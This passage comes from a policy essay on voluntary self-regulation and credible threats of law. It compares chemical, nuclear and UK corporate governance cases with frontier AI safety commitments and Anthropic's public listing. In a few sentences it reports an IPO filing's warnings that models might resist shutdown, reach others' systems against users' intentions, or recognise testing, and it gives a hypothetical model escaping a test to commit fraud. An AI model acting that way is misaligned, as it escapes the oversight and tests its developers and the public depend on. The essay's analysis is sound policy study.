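3. Companies try out ways of meeting the goals, and the ones that work become industry practice.
4. If too few companies follow the practice, or it proves inadequate, the government writes it into law and may add further requirements.

AI safety methods are new, so nobody yet knows which rules would work, and a bad rule can do harm for years. Wildeford cites the American environmental review law, which he says has delayed clean energy projects, with full reviews sometimes taking more than four or five years. A voluntary trial lets legislators see whether a practice is workable before they require it.

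His example of the whole process is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and regulators later built on them. The example, which he only outlines, shows that voluntary practice can become law, but not how often it does. A fair estimate would also have to count the voluntary schemes that never led to law. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice partly fit his sequence, since both came after companies had begun to publish safety frameworks. But public worry about AI could have led to both even without the frameworks.

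The process can start without a specialist AI regulator, but it relies on older institutions. Wildeford notes that existing law already covers many misuses of AI. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million. It could do so because it had a 1991 law on robocalls, investigators and the power to impose penalties. Industry practice could also influence negligence cases, but only where courts can hear them. Wildeford says public pressure on companies to keep their promises depends on governments and people paying attention, and they can do that only if they can find out what the companies did. He therefore relies on three of the five supporting conditions from the beginning, namely regulator capacity, liability rules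 and public reporting.

Wildeford also acknowledges that AI might break this process. Companies can change or abandon their commitments, and competition gives them a reason to do so. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems can improve greatly within a couple of years. The third step also depends on learning from mistakes. In 1911 a dam failure in Austin, Pennsylvania killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A much larger disaster might leave no chance to apply the lesson. The stepping-stone argument is therefore more convincing for frequent, limited harms than for the severe risks that safety frameworks mainly address, and Wildeford expects that stronger measures will soon be necessary.

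### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more formal system in which several private bodies would set safety standards and compete with one another. He doubts that a government agency could keep up with AI, and he worries that a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying from every group that wanted to slow the technology down.

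Under the proposal, as described in the commentary *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish standards and audit AI companies once a year if they chose to apply for certification. In return, a company would get a "safe harbor" that prevents people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model from suing it under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury.

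A company loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw it if the company stops meeting the standards. The company also remains liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from a test and defrauds people. Ball leaves open a further exception for very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million.

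This design could work without a disclosure market because it does not need shareholders to read anything. But it depends heavily on liability, since relief from lawsuits is the main reason to join. Suppose certification costs a company $10 million a year. If the company expects to lose $50 million a year in misuse cases, it will join. If courts hardly ever hold developers responsible and it expects to lose only $2 million, it will stay out, unless it wants the certificate for its reputation. Uncertainty could help the scheme, since a company that fears one enormous verdict may pay for protection even when the average loss is small. But where nobody can bring a credible case, the state has little to offer in exchange for better safety.

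The proposal also assumes a capable regulator, even though it is partly motivated by distrust of government regulators. AI companies may prefer the private body with the easiest standards, and a body that earns its income from certification has a financial reason to offer them. The commission is supposed to prevent this by auditing the private bodies and revoking the licences of negligent ones. It must therefore know enough about AI safety to tell a sensible standard from a lax one. It must also be willing to revoke a licence even when this removes legal protection from every company the body had certified, which a weak commission would probably hesitate to do.

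When asked for a working example of competing private regulators, Ball pointed to the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market. A company can list there only if it hires a private "nominated adviser", which confirms that it meets the admission rules, oversees it afterwards and reports breaches to the exchange. The example shows that private overseers can compete for clients, but these advisers work in London under an established exchange, so it doesn't show that the arrangement would work without strong institutions.

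*Liability for Misuse of Models* suggests making private bodies publish their test methods and results, which Ball's proposal permits but does not require. These bodies would also put up capital they could lose, and AI companies would carry insurance and bear more of the cost of large harms. Insurers would then examine a company's safety tests with their own money at stake, much as the Cadbury Committee hoped shareholders would examine a company's explanations.

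## The case that a credible threat of regulation is what counts

On one view of self-regulation, companies keep voluntary promises mainly when they believe the government would otherwise compel them, so threats like the Cadbury Committee's warning of legislation matter much more than the quality of companies' investors or published explanations.

This view requires less of outsiders than Sarkar's, which needs somebody who can judge each company's reasons for departing from a provision. A government that threatens a whole industry with a law doesn't have to read those reasons, as long as it notices whether pollution or accidents are falling and can pass and enforce the law if they are not.

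### What a threat is worth to one company

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, turned this idea into an economic model. A regulator offers a polluter a deal: if the company cuts its pollution by an agreed amount, the regulator will not seek a law. The company compares the cost of the deal with what it expects to lose by refusing. In simple form:

largest voluntary cost the company accepts = probability of regulation × cost of regulation

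Suppose a law would cost a company 100. If the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, it will accept a voluntary cost of up to 30, but only up to 5 if it thinks the chance is 5%.

The regulator also has a minimum offer it will accept. Suppose the law would make the company cut 80 tonnes of pollution at 1.25 a tonne, for a total cost of 100. Under a voluntary deal, the company can choose its own methods and pays only 1 a tonne. If the chance of the law passing is 30%, the company's expected cost without a deal is 30, so it will agree to cut up to 30 tonnes. If the regulator refuses a deal, it can expect a cut of 30% of 80 tonnes, or 24. Any deal between 24 and 30 tonnes therefore suits both sides. If the chance is 5%, the range is 4 to 5 tonnes.

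This illustrates a result in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a working paper the two economists had published the year before. With a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, but the amount of clean-up depends on the probability of legislation. A strong enough threat can produce the level of clean-up that is best for society, but doesn't guarantee it. The existence of an agreement is therefore very weak evidence of its value, since a government can get a company to sign one even with no credible threat of legislation.

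The simple rule assumes that the deal removes the threat entirely. If the company still expects a 20% chance of a law after cooperating, cooperation lowers the chance by only 10 points and is worth 10 to the company, not 30. Under this model, a company that expects the law regardless has no reason to act early, except perhaps to prepare.

The cost of regulation also depends on enforcement. If a company expects to evade half the cost of a law because there are few inspectors, a 30% chance of that law passing gives it only as much reason to self-regulate as a 15% chance of a fully enforced one. The threat of regulation therefore can't replace regulator capacity, even when a parliament is eager to legislate, because companies discount a law they don't expect anyone to enforce.

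### One threat and many companies

Governments usually threaten a whole industry with regulation, which gives each company a reason to leave voluntary action to the others. Suppose that if an industry of ten companies does nothing, there is a 30% chance of a law that would cost each company 100. Removing that risk is worth 30 to each company. But if one company's refusal to act raises the chance of the law by only 3 points, that company will pay no more than 3 to take part. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

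*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and finds that some companies can still have a reason to take part when others free-ride. Suppose there are ten companies, meeting the target costs 140 in total, and the tax would cost each company 30. Five companies could meet the target for 28 each. If one of them left, the other four would have to pay 35 each, so they would give up and all ten would face the tax. Each of the five therefore stays, even though the other five pay nothing.

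The example leaves out competition between the two groups. If the five that pay have to raise their prices, they may lose customers to the five that don't, and each could easily lose more than the 2 it saves by staying.

### Responsible Care

In October 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme with almost no penalties. The industry's reputation was poor, partly because a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered from the failings of the others.

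Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but not how much to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, with no outside verification required. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements, and a member of its board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

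King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the reports that American factories have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987 on their emissions of listed toxic chemicals. The data ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in the programme, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

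Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals based on the smallest spill that companies must report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and branch of industry.

In 1990 the members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than their size and branch of the industry would predict. This makes sense if companies with the most to hide or the most to lose had the most reason to join. The study found no evidence that members cut emissions faster than other companies once they had joined, and in its basic regressions they improved more slowly than the rest of the industry.

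The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. That test depends mostly on the companies that joined or left during the period, because a company that was always a member gives no before-and-after comparison. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study did not measure workplace accidents or the safety of chemicals in transport, which other parts of the programme addressed.

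The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and emissions fell faster after 1990. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

These companies did face a threat of regulation. Their association had existed since 1872 partly to protect them from it, and they knew that a few bad performers could lead to rules for everybody. But the threat was to the industry as a whole, so each member could hope that the others would clean up. The association could also reduce the threat without reducing pollution. King and Lenox point out that the companies were protecting a shared reputation, which an association can do by changing public opinion. In the terms of the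 Segerson and Miceli model, advertising that lowers the probability of a law is as useful to companies as cleaner factories, and possibly cheaper.

The study did not compare periods of strong and weak threat, so it can't show that a stronger threat would have worked. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. The industry had moved some way towards this by 2002, when it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign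 groups, and often use third parties to check compliance.

### Being watched and being threatened

A company that makes a promise under threat of regulation may still not keep it. Suppose a company faces an expected loss of 30 from the threat and avoids it by signing a deal that would cost 28 to carry out. It then spends 5 on appearing to comply. If nobody checks, it saves 23. If there is a 50% chance that the regulator finds out and revives the threat, cheating costs 5 plus half of 30, or 20, which is still cheaper than 28. At a 90% chance of discovery, cheating costs 32, so the company keeps its promise.

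Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when facilities that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance. Their sample consisted of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, from 1993 to 2003.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. The study therefore suggests that government pressure can help through close monitoring, but that commitments made under threat of punishment are less reliable.

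Short and Toffel's explanation is that some organisations want to obey the law, and self-regulation can build on that motive. A facility that volunteers a commitment probably has some of this motive already, whereas one that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten the facilities they trust least, which might have performed badly even without a threat.

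The researchers also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, and concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. This is a problem for any government that wants to use voluntary promises to reform an industry's worst companies, because the promises seem to work best with companies that already had good compliance records.

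### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation most readily cite the apparent success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to set standards and inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute in 1994, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

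INPO had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO passed its assessment of a member to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's private criticism therefore risked having its plant shut down. INPO rarely needed this power, but its members had seen that it was real.

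The operators also shared some of the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, operators of other large reactors must contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a direct reason to want the others inspected properly, and to accept inspection itself. Chemical companies shared the bad publicity after Bhopal, but they did not have to share Union Carbide's bills.

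Other conditions made the institute's work easier. It had far fewer members than the chemical association, and because government regulation limited competition among its members, an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a careless rival.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO may have made plants safer than the NRC could have alone, but its record is no evidence of what it would have achieved without the NRC.

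### What can replace a strong state

If voluntary promises need a government that could compel companies, they will be weakest where the state is weak, which is also where an alternative to government is most needed. Political scientists call the prospect of government intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) ask what happens where the state is too weak to adopt and enforce binding rules. They argue that researchers have overlooked functional equivalents, which are other pressures that have the same effect as the threat of intervention.

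A credible threat could plausibly come from someone other than the government, such as a foreign customer. An exporter that sees a 20% chance of losing a contract worth 100 will spend up to 20 on meeting the customer's standards, whatever its own government does. A development bank might make cleaner production a condition of a loan, or a campaign group might organise a boycott. These pressures affect some companies much more than others. A tannery that sells leather to a famous European shoe brand has to worry about all of them, but one that sells to local workshops might not face any.

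Börzel later qualified her argument in *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (2012). She accepts that something else may replace the threat of regulation, but argues that states do more than make threats. The exporter's foreign customer, for example, cannot provide a local court or a reliable register of who owns the factory.

Colombia, which has used voluntary agreements more than most countries, offers a test of them under a weaker regulator. Supporters hoped that negotiating with polluters would get around weak institutions. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak*, Blackman, Lyon and Sisto (2006) noted that little was known about whether this was likely to work. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements in Developing Countries*, Blackman, Uribe and colleagues (2012) found that Colombian officials had used the agreements mainly to build capacity for wider environmental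 reform. It was questionable whether the agreements reduced pollution more than companies would have done anyway. The journal version (2013) is based on four prominent agreements.

The Segerson and Miceli model would predict a weak effect on pollution in a country where companies do not expect strict enforcement. But the officials' motive gives some support to the rival argument that voluntary codes can come before strong institutions. If a young regulator learned who the polluters were and what they could afford by negotiating with companies, the agreements may have been worth having even though the air and water were no cleaner at first. Four cases in one country can't show how often regulators learn this way, or whether Colombia could have built the same capacity faster by enforcing a simple law.

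### Why competition makes AI promises unstable

An AI company that keeps a promise to delay a dangerous model may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't wait. The nuclear operators mostly escaped this problem. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of such losses puts voluntary commitments under constant pressure, which grows as more money is at stake. She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

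In this example, two companies have promised to delay a risky model, and each now decides whether to keep its promise. The numbers are hypothetical profits.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| A breaks its promise | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B keeps its promise, A earns 10 by breaking its own and 8 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A earns 5 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking its promise in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 5, when they would have earned 8 each by keeping their promises. If breaking a promise carried an expected penalty of 3, each company would do better by keeping its promise whatever the other did.

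Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and suppliers of computing power behind billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company that began with a sincere interest in safety would have to act like its rivals to keep its funding.

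Statements from Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development, fit this prediction. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his account suggests that competition can distort a company's safety tests before it breaks any promise. Everyone involved has a reason to hope for a negative result if a positive one means stopping work while others continue.

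These accounts come from people defending their own company's decision, and competition is a more flattering reason than a change of priorities. The two-company example also omits possible rewards for caution. Business customers might pay more for a model they trust, and a company that releases a dangerous one might suffer most if something goes wrong. Companies also face the same rivals with every new model, so one could promise to wait only as long as the others do. That requires each company to know what the others are building. It may also raise legal problems, since King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

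The AI commitments resemble Responsible Care more than INPO in most of the ways that seem to have mattered.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Each company | Other operators and the NRC | Mostly each company, with some outside evaluators |
| Who can punish a company that lags behind? | The association, which expelled nobody | The NRC | Public authorities, under a few new state and EU laws |
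| Do companies pay for each other's accidents? | No | Partly | No |
| How strong is competition? | Strong | Limited | Strong |

AI companies are closer to the nuclear operators in one respect, which is that only a few are at the frontier. Each therefore has a noticeable effect on whether the public and politicians demand a law, whereas one of 1,500 chemical producers could escape notice much more easily.

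### Mandatory audits before release

Some critics of voluntary commitments conclude that governments should impose rules instead of threatening to. In a typical proposal, an outside body sets a safety standard, independent auditors check each new frontier model against it, a regulator can block the release of a model that fails, and companies report incidents afterwards. Because the rule covers all the leading companies, none of them loses ground to the others by delaying a release. In the two-company example, the regulator removes the option of breaking the promise.

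Gallagher agrees that companies should not assess themselves but doubts that audits would be enough. If a company writes its own standard, an auditor may confirm that it has met an undemanding one. She compares this with financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. For AI, she points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would define the results it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways to achieve them. This resembles Ball's scheme for private regulators, though Ball would let companies decide whether to apply.

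Ball responds to stricter proposals by arguing that nobody knows enough yet to write good standards. Gallagher reports that Ball sees the lack of detailed requirements in California's Senate Bill 53 as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to decide what is best. Suppose a law requires every new model to pass a written test on dangerous biology, and two years later the greater danger comes from models that can carry out long projects without supervision. Companies would still have to run the old test, and a model that passed would carry an official certificate that didn't cover the new danger. People might trust that model more than one with no certificate.

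Supporters of mandatory audits answer that a law can require an audit without specifying the tests, and let an expert body revise them. They add that aviation, medicine and nuclear power all had binding rules before their safety science was mature, and that the rules gave companies a reason to develop it. Wildeford argues instead that airlines tried out good practices before regulators adopted them. Airlines and regulators probably influenced each other throughout, so aviation doesn't settle whether voluntary practice or regulation should come first in AI.

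Comply-or-explain is a possible compromise. A company would have to run the standard test or explain, before release, why a different test was better. That would make it easier to abandon an outdated test, but it would bring back Sarkar's problem in a difficult form. Somebody would have to judge the explanation quickly, while the company lost money every week it waited, and the people who best understood the new test might well work for the company.

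### How credible is the federal threat?

Companies had little reason to fear a federal safety law in the autumn of 2026. The White House had published recommendations for AI legislation in March. According to Gallagher, it proposed that federal law override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. In September the President chose a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Nobody has measured how likely companies think a federal law is, but these decisions suggest that their position is closer to the 5% example than to the 30% one.

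The March recommendations could weaken the threat from other governments too. Suppose a company sees a 25% chance of a demanding new state law and, independently, a 5% chance of a federal one. Its chance of facing at least one is about 29%. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI and put nothing in their place, that chance would fall to 5%. Under the Segerson and Miceli rule, if a law would cost the company 100, the most it would spend on voluntary safety would fall from about 29 to 5. But the states can still legislate unless Congress acts on the recommendations.

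The threat may be somewhat stronger than it looks. Presidents and congressional majorities change. A 5% chance of regulation each year becomes about 23% over five years, and a serious accident could raise it suddenly. Existing agencies can also use old laws, as the Federal Communications Commission did over the cloned voice of President Biden. American companies that want European customers must also consider EU rules, which are therefore a partial equivalent, in Börzel and Risse's sense, of the pressure that the US government does not apply.

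A law that might arrive in five years is still a weak reason to delay a model this month, because the company would start losing out immediately. A law passed after an accident would also apply to careful and careless companies alike, so a company can't be sure that being careful will spare it from regulation. If Short and Toffel's findings on air pollution carry over to AI, a sterner warning from the White House would probably achieve less than giving a federal agency the staff and access to examine frontier models regularly.

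## Whether investors police the explanations

Britain is the best place to test whether investors make comply-or-explain work, because it has used the method longest and relies on large institutional investors to judge the explanations. If those investors rarely act on what companies write, a developed disclosure market isn't enough on its own to make explanations honest and useful.

### What 245 companies wrote

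Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London. The reports ran from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004, after the Combined Code had replaced the Cadbury Code. The researchers checked compliance with eight provisions, including separate people as chair and chief executive, a senior independent director who could hear concerns about the board, and notice periods of no more than a year for executives. The 1,286 company-years of data gave 10,288 cases in which a company either complied with a provision or departed from it.

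Companies complied in 8,712 of these cases, or 84.7%. Average compliance rose from 76.7% at the start to 91.4% at the end, with the largest rises for provisions that were new or stricter than Cadbury's. Compliance with the limit on notice periods, for example, went from 35% to 80%. The study has no comparison group outside the code, so it can't show how much of the rise the code caused. It also covers only companies in the index at the end of 2003, which leaves out any that had failed or shrunk by then.

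The explanations were much weaker. The code required companies to give a reason for each departure, but large companies with professional shareholders gave none for roughly 270 of the 1,576 departures (17%).

Arcot and colleagues sorted the remaining explanations by whether they contained specific facts about the company that a reader could check. In 1998 BBA explained that it had no senior independent director because three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle before choosing one. A shareholder could confirm the appointments and check the next year whether the reason still applied. Reuters gave no company-specific facts in 1999, when it departed from the same provision "because it considers such an appointment to be unnecessary at present".

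Companies complied with a typical provision in about 90 of every 100 company-years. Of the ten departures, two had no explanation, six had a general one like Reuters' and two had a specific one like BBA's. The specific explanations may include some that made no business sense, because the researchers did not assess this.

The results differed between provisions. Companies without a senior independent director gave specific reasons in more than 40% of cases, and the reasons varied, which suggests that the freedom to depart from the code had some value. But companies that departed from the provisions on the number of non-executive directors, their independence or the make-up of the pay committee more often gave no explanation than a specific one. Compliance with the first two of these provisions was already 98% and 95%, so the researchers thought little would be lost by making them compulsory.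 This is a small British example of the late stage in Sarkar's inverted U.

### What shareholders responded to

The study also compared the share returns of two hypothetical portfolios. One held companies that fully complied or gave specific explanations for their departures, and the other held companies that gave general explanations or none. The first earned 5% a year more. When two of the researchers grouped companies by size and by the ratio of book value to market value, the gap grew to more than 12% a year. Compliance itself made no significant difference, and companies that gave specific reasons for departing did about as well as those that complied.

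A lasting gap in returns suggests that investors missed something they could have read in the annual report, not that they punished bad explanations. Suppose investors want to earn 10% a year, and a well-run company will be worth 110 in a year's time and a badly run one 99. If investors use the explanations to tell the two apart, they pay 100 for the first and 90 for the second, and earn 10% on each. If they ignore the explanations and pay 100 for both, they earn 10% on the first and lose 1% on the second. Arcot and colleagues also concluded that investors had missed the information, since a gap of 12% could hardly last if many were trading on it.

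The researchers did not adjust this figure for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, though they thought it probably differed between the two groups. If momentum accounts for the gap, the returns can't be used to tell whether investors read explanations. The abstract of the journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), mentions standard explanations and problems with monitoring but not share returns.

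The evidence on how companies behaved over time doesn't depend on share prices. Most companies kept the same type of explanation from year to year until they suddenly complied. Arcot and colleagues did not see companies move from general to specific explanations before complying, as companies might have done if shareholders had been asking for better reasons. Only one of the companies that stopped complying gave a specific reason that wasn't temporary.

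They also found that companies with poor explanations switched to compliance faster than companies with good ones, which is more favourable to investors. Shareholders may have noticed the weak explanations and demanded compliance rather than better ones, which would be a crude but useful kind of policing. Or companies without a real reason for departing from the code may have had less to lose by complying. The researchers favoured the view that any pressure was towards compliance.

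Critics use the term "box-ticking" for investors who check whether a company follows each provision and mark it down for any departure, whatever the reason. The legal scholar Marc Moore described the habit in *Whispering Sweet Nothings*, his 2009 article on the limits of informal conformance in British governance. Companies had complained about it too. In a November 2005 letter to the Financial Times, which Arcot and colleagues quote, the chairman of Informa wrote that explanations were "at best ignored by some shareholders organisations" and that, at worst, shareholders criticised the company for not having every box ticked.

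Box-ticking is annoying for a company with a good reason for departing from the code, but it can make sense for the investor. In 2004, 44% of the companies in the study departed from at least one provision, so a fund with shares in 300 such companies would have had about 130 sets of explanations to assess. If each set took half a day, rather than the minutes needed to check boxes, the fund would spend 65 working days a year on them. A fund that owned 1% of a company would pay for all of its own reading but receive only 1% of the benefit from any improvement.

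Shareholders sometimes intervened, but often late. The supermarket company Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and gave poor explanations or none. It had no non-executive directors and no audit committee. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business was doing well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and that July it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. It did not appoint its first non-executive director until March 2005, under pressure from shareholders, and four more joined by September. By July 2005 its shares had fallen almost 40% behind the FTSE 100 index.

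Better governance might not have prevented the trouble with Safeway. Still, the shareholders had the information for years and used it only after they had lost money. That delay is tolerable when the loss is a fall in the share price, because the shareholders who failed to act bear most of it.

### Where explanations stand now

Explanations have probably improved since 2004, though not steadily. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported that the FRC's 2023 review still found unexplained departures, along with companies that gave only a timetable for complying. The FRC (2025) was more positive, saying that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific reasons and calling such explanations "just as valid as compliance". But the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) described the quality of explanations as inconsistent and still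 in need of improvement.

The later assessment covers more departures, and some of the companies may have been new to writing explanations. Macfarlanes notes that nearly all of them identified the provision they had departed from, so the silence that Arcot and colleagues found has probably become rarer. But a company can identify a provision without giving a good reason for departing from it.

The FRC's own examples show how hard it is to judge a reason. Provision 21 recommends that an outsider help to review the board's performance at least every three years. In its 2025 review, the FRC criticised a company that had used an anonymous questionnaire instead and explained only that this was enough to produce honest answers. In the FRC's "more robust" example, an external review had been due in 2021, but the board was changing so much that each year the nomination committee decided an outsider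 would add little. The company held internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and would choose a method for 2025 later.

The second explanation is more informative. It also reveals that the company kept postponing the same review and still hadn't promised to hold one, which could lead a sceptical investor to vote against the chair. The FRC's review shows that investors have more information than they did in 2004, but it covers only what companies wrote, not whether any shareholder replied.

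*Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) called for the code to be abolished. The British evidence supports a narrower criticism, that investors did little to improve the explanations, even though compliance with visible provisions rose a great deal in a developed disclosure market. This pattern also fits the 41-country study of board reforms, which examined features that outsiders can easily check.

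AI safety commitments would depend on investors scrutinizing companies' explanations, the part of the comply-or-explain system that worked less well. An investor would need technical knowledge and access to the test results to judge why a company replaced one test for biological weapons risk with another.

### Which AI companies have public shareholders

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia have been publicly traded for years and have published safety frameworks, but frontier models account for only part of their value. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Nvidia from selling chips. Suppose frontier models make up 10% of a company's value, and a broken safety promise cuts the value of that business by 5%. The share price should then fall by 0.5%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary daily change.

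Shareholders' votes are also unequal at some companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders have shares with extra votes, whereas Nvidia has no special share class for its founder. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's arrangements in the same tradition as those of Meta and Musk's companies.

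SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite business, so it is another unclear signal about AI safety.

Anthropic offers a clearer test because it sells little besides its models. It filed publicly for a listing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the company sold the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The shares closed the first day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

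OpenAI was still private in November 2026. That month its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027. The Reuters report of his remarks, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026), mentioned earlier delays to the company's plans but no filing.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a 335-page document in which Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models might resist being shut down or gain access to other people's computer systems against a user's intentions, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

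In a draft that Wang and Soni reviewed for Reuters, Anthropic warned that models may recognise when the company is testing them, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Safety frameworks depend on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic was telling investors that its main safety check could fail.

Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of the draft, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX. These counts are weak evidence because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News, and one reason is that they may be sued over what they leave out. But the blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

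Even a frank risk warning differs from an explanation under a comply-or-explain code, which has to account for a particular departure from the code. A company can warn that its tests may miss a dangerous ability without disclosing whether it ran every test it had promised for its latest model. The warning covers the future in general terms and remains true whatever the company does. By the standard Arcot and colleagues applied, most risk warnings would count as general.

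Investors also lack some basic figures. Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and the returns on it unclear, but Wang and Soni found no figure in the draft for its spending on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. An investor can't tell from one week whether the share is rising or falling, or how it compares with a rival's.

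### Who can outvote the founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the company's profits and value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
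| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share has more votes on general matters than all other shares combined. Its votes don't depend on how much of the company the founders own, and new shares can't dilute them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of the seven can control the result, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

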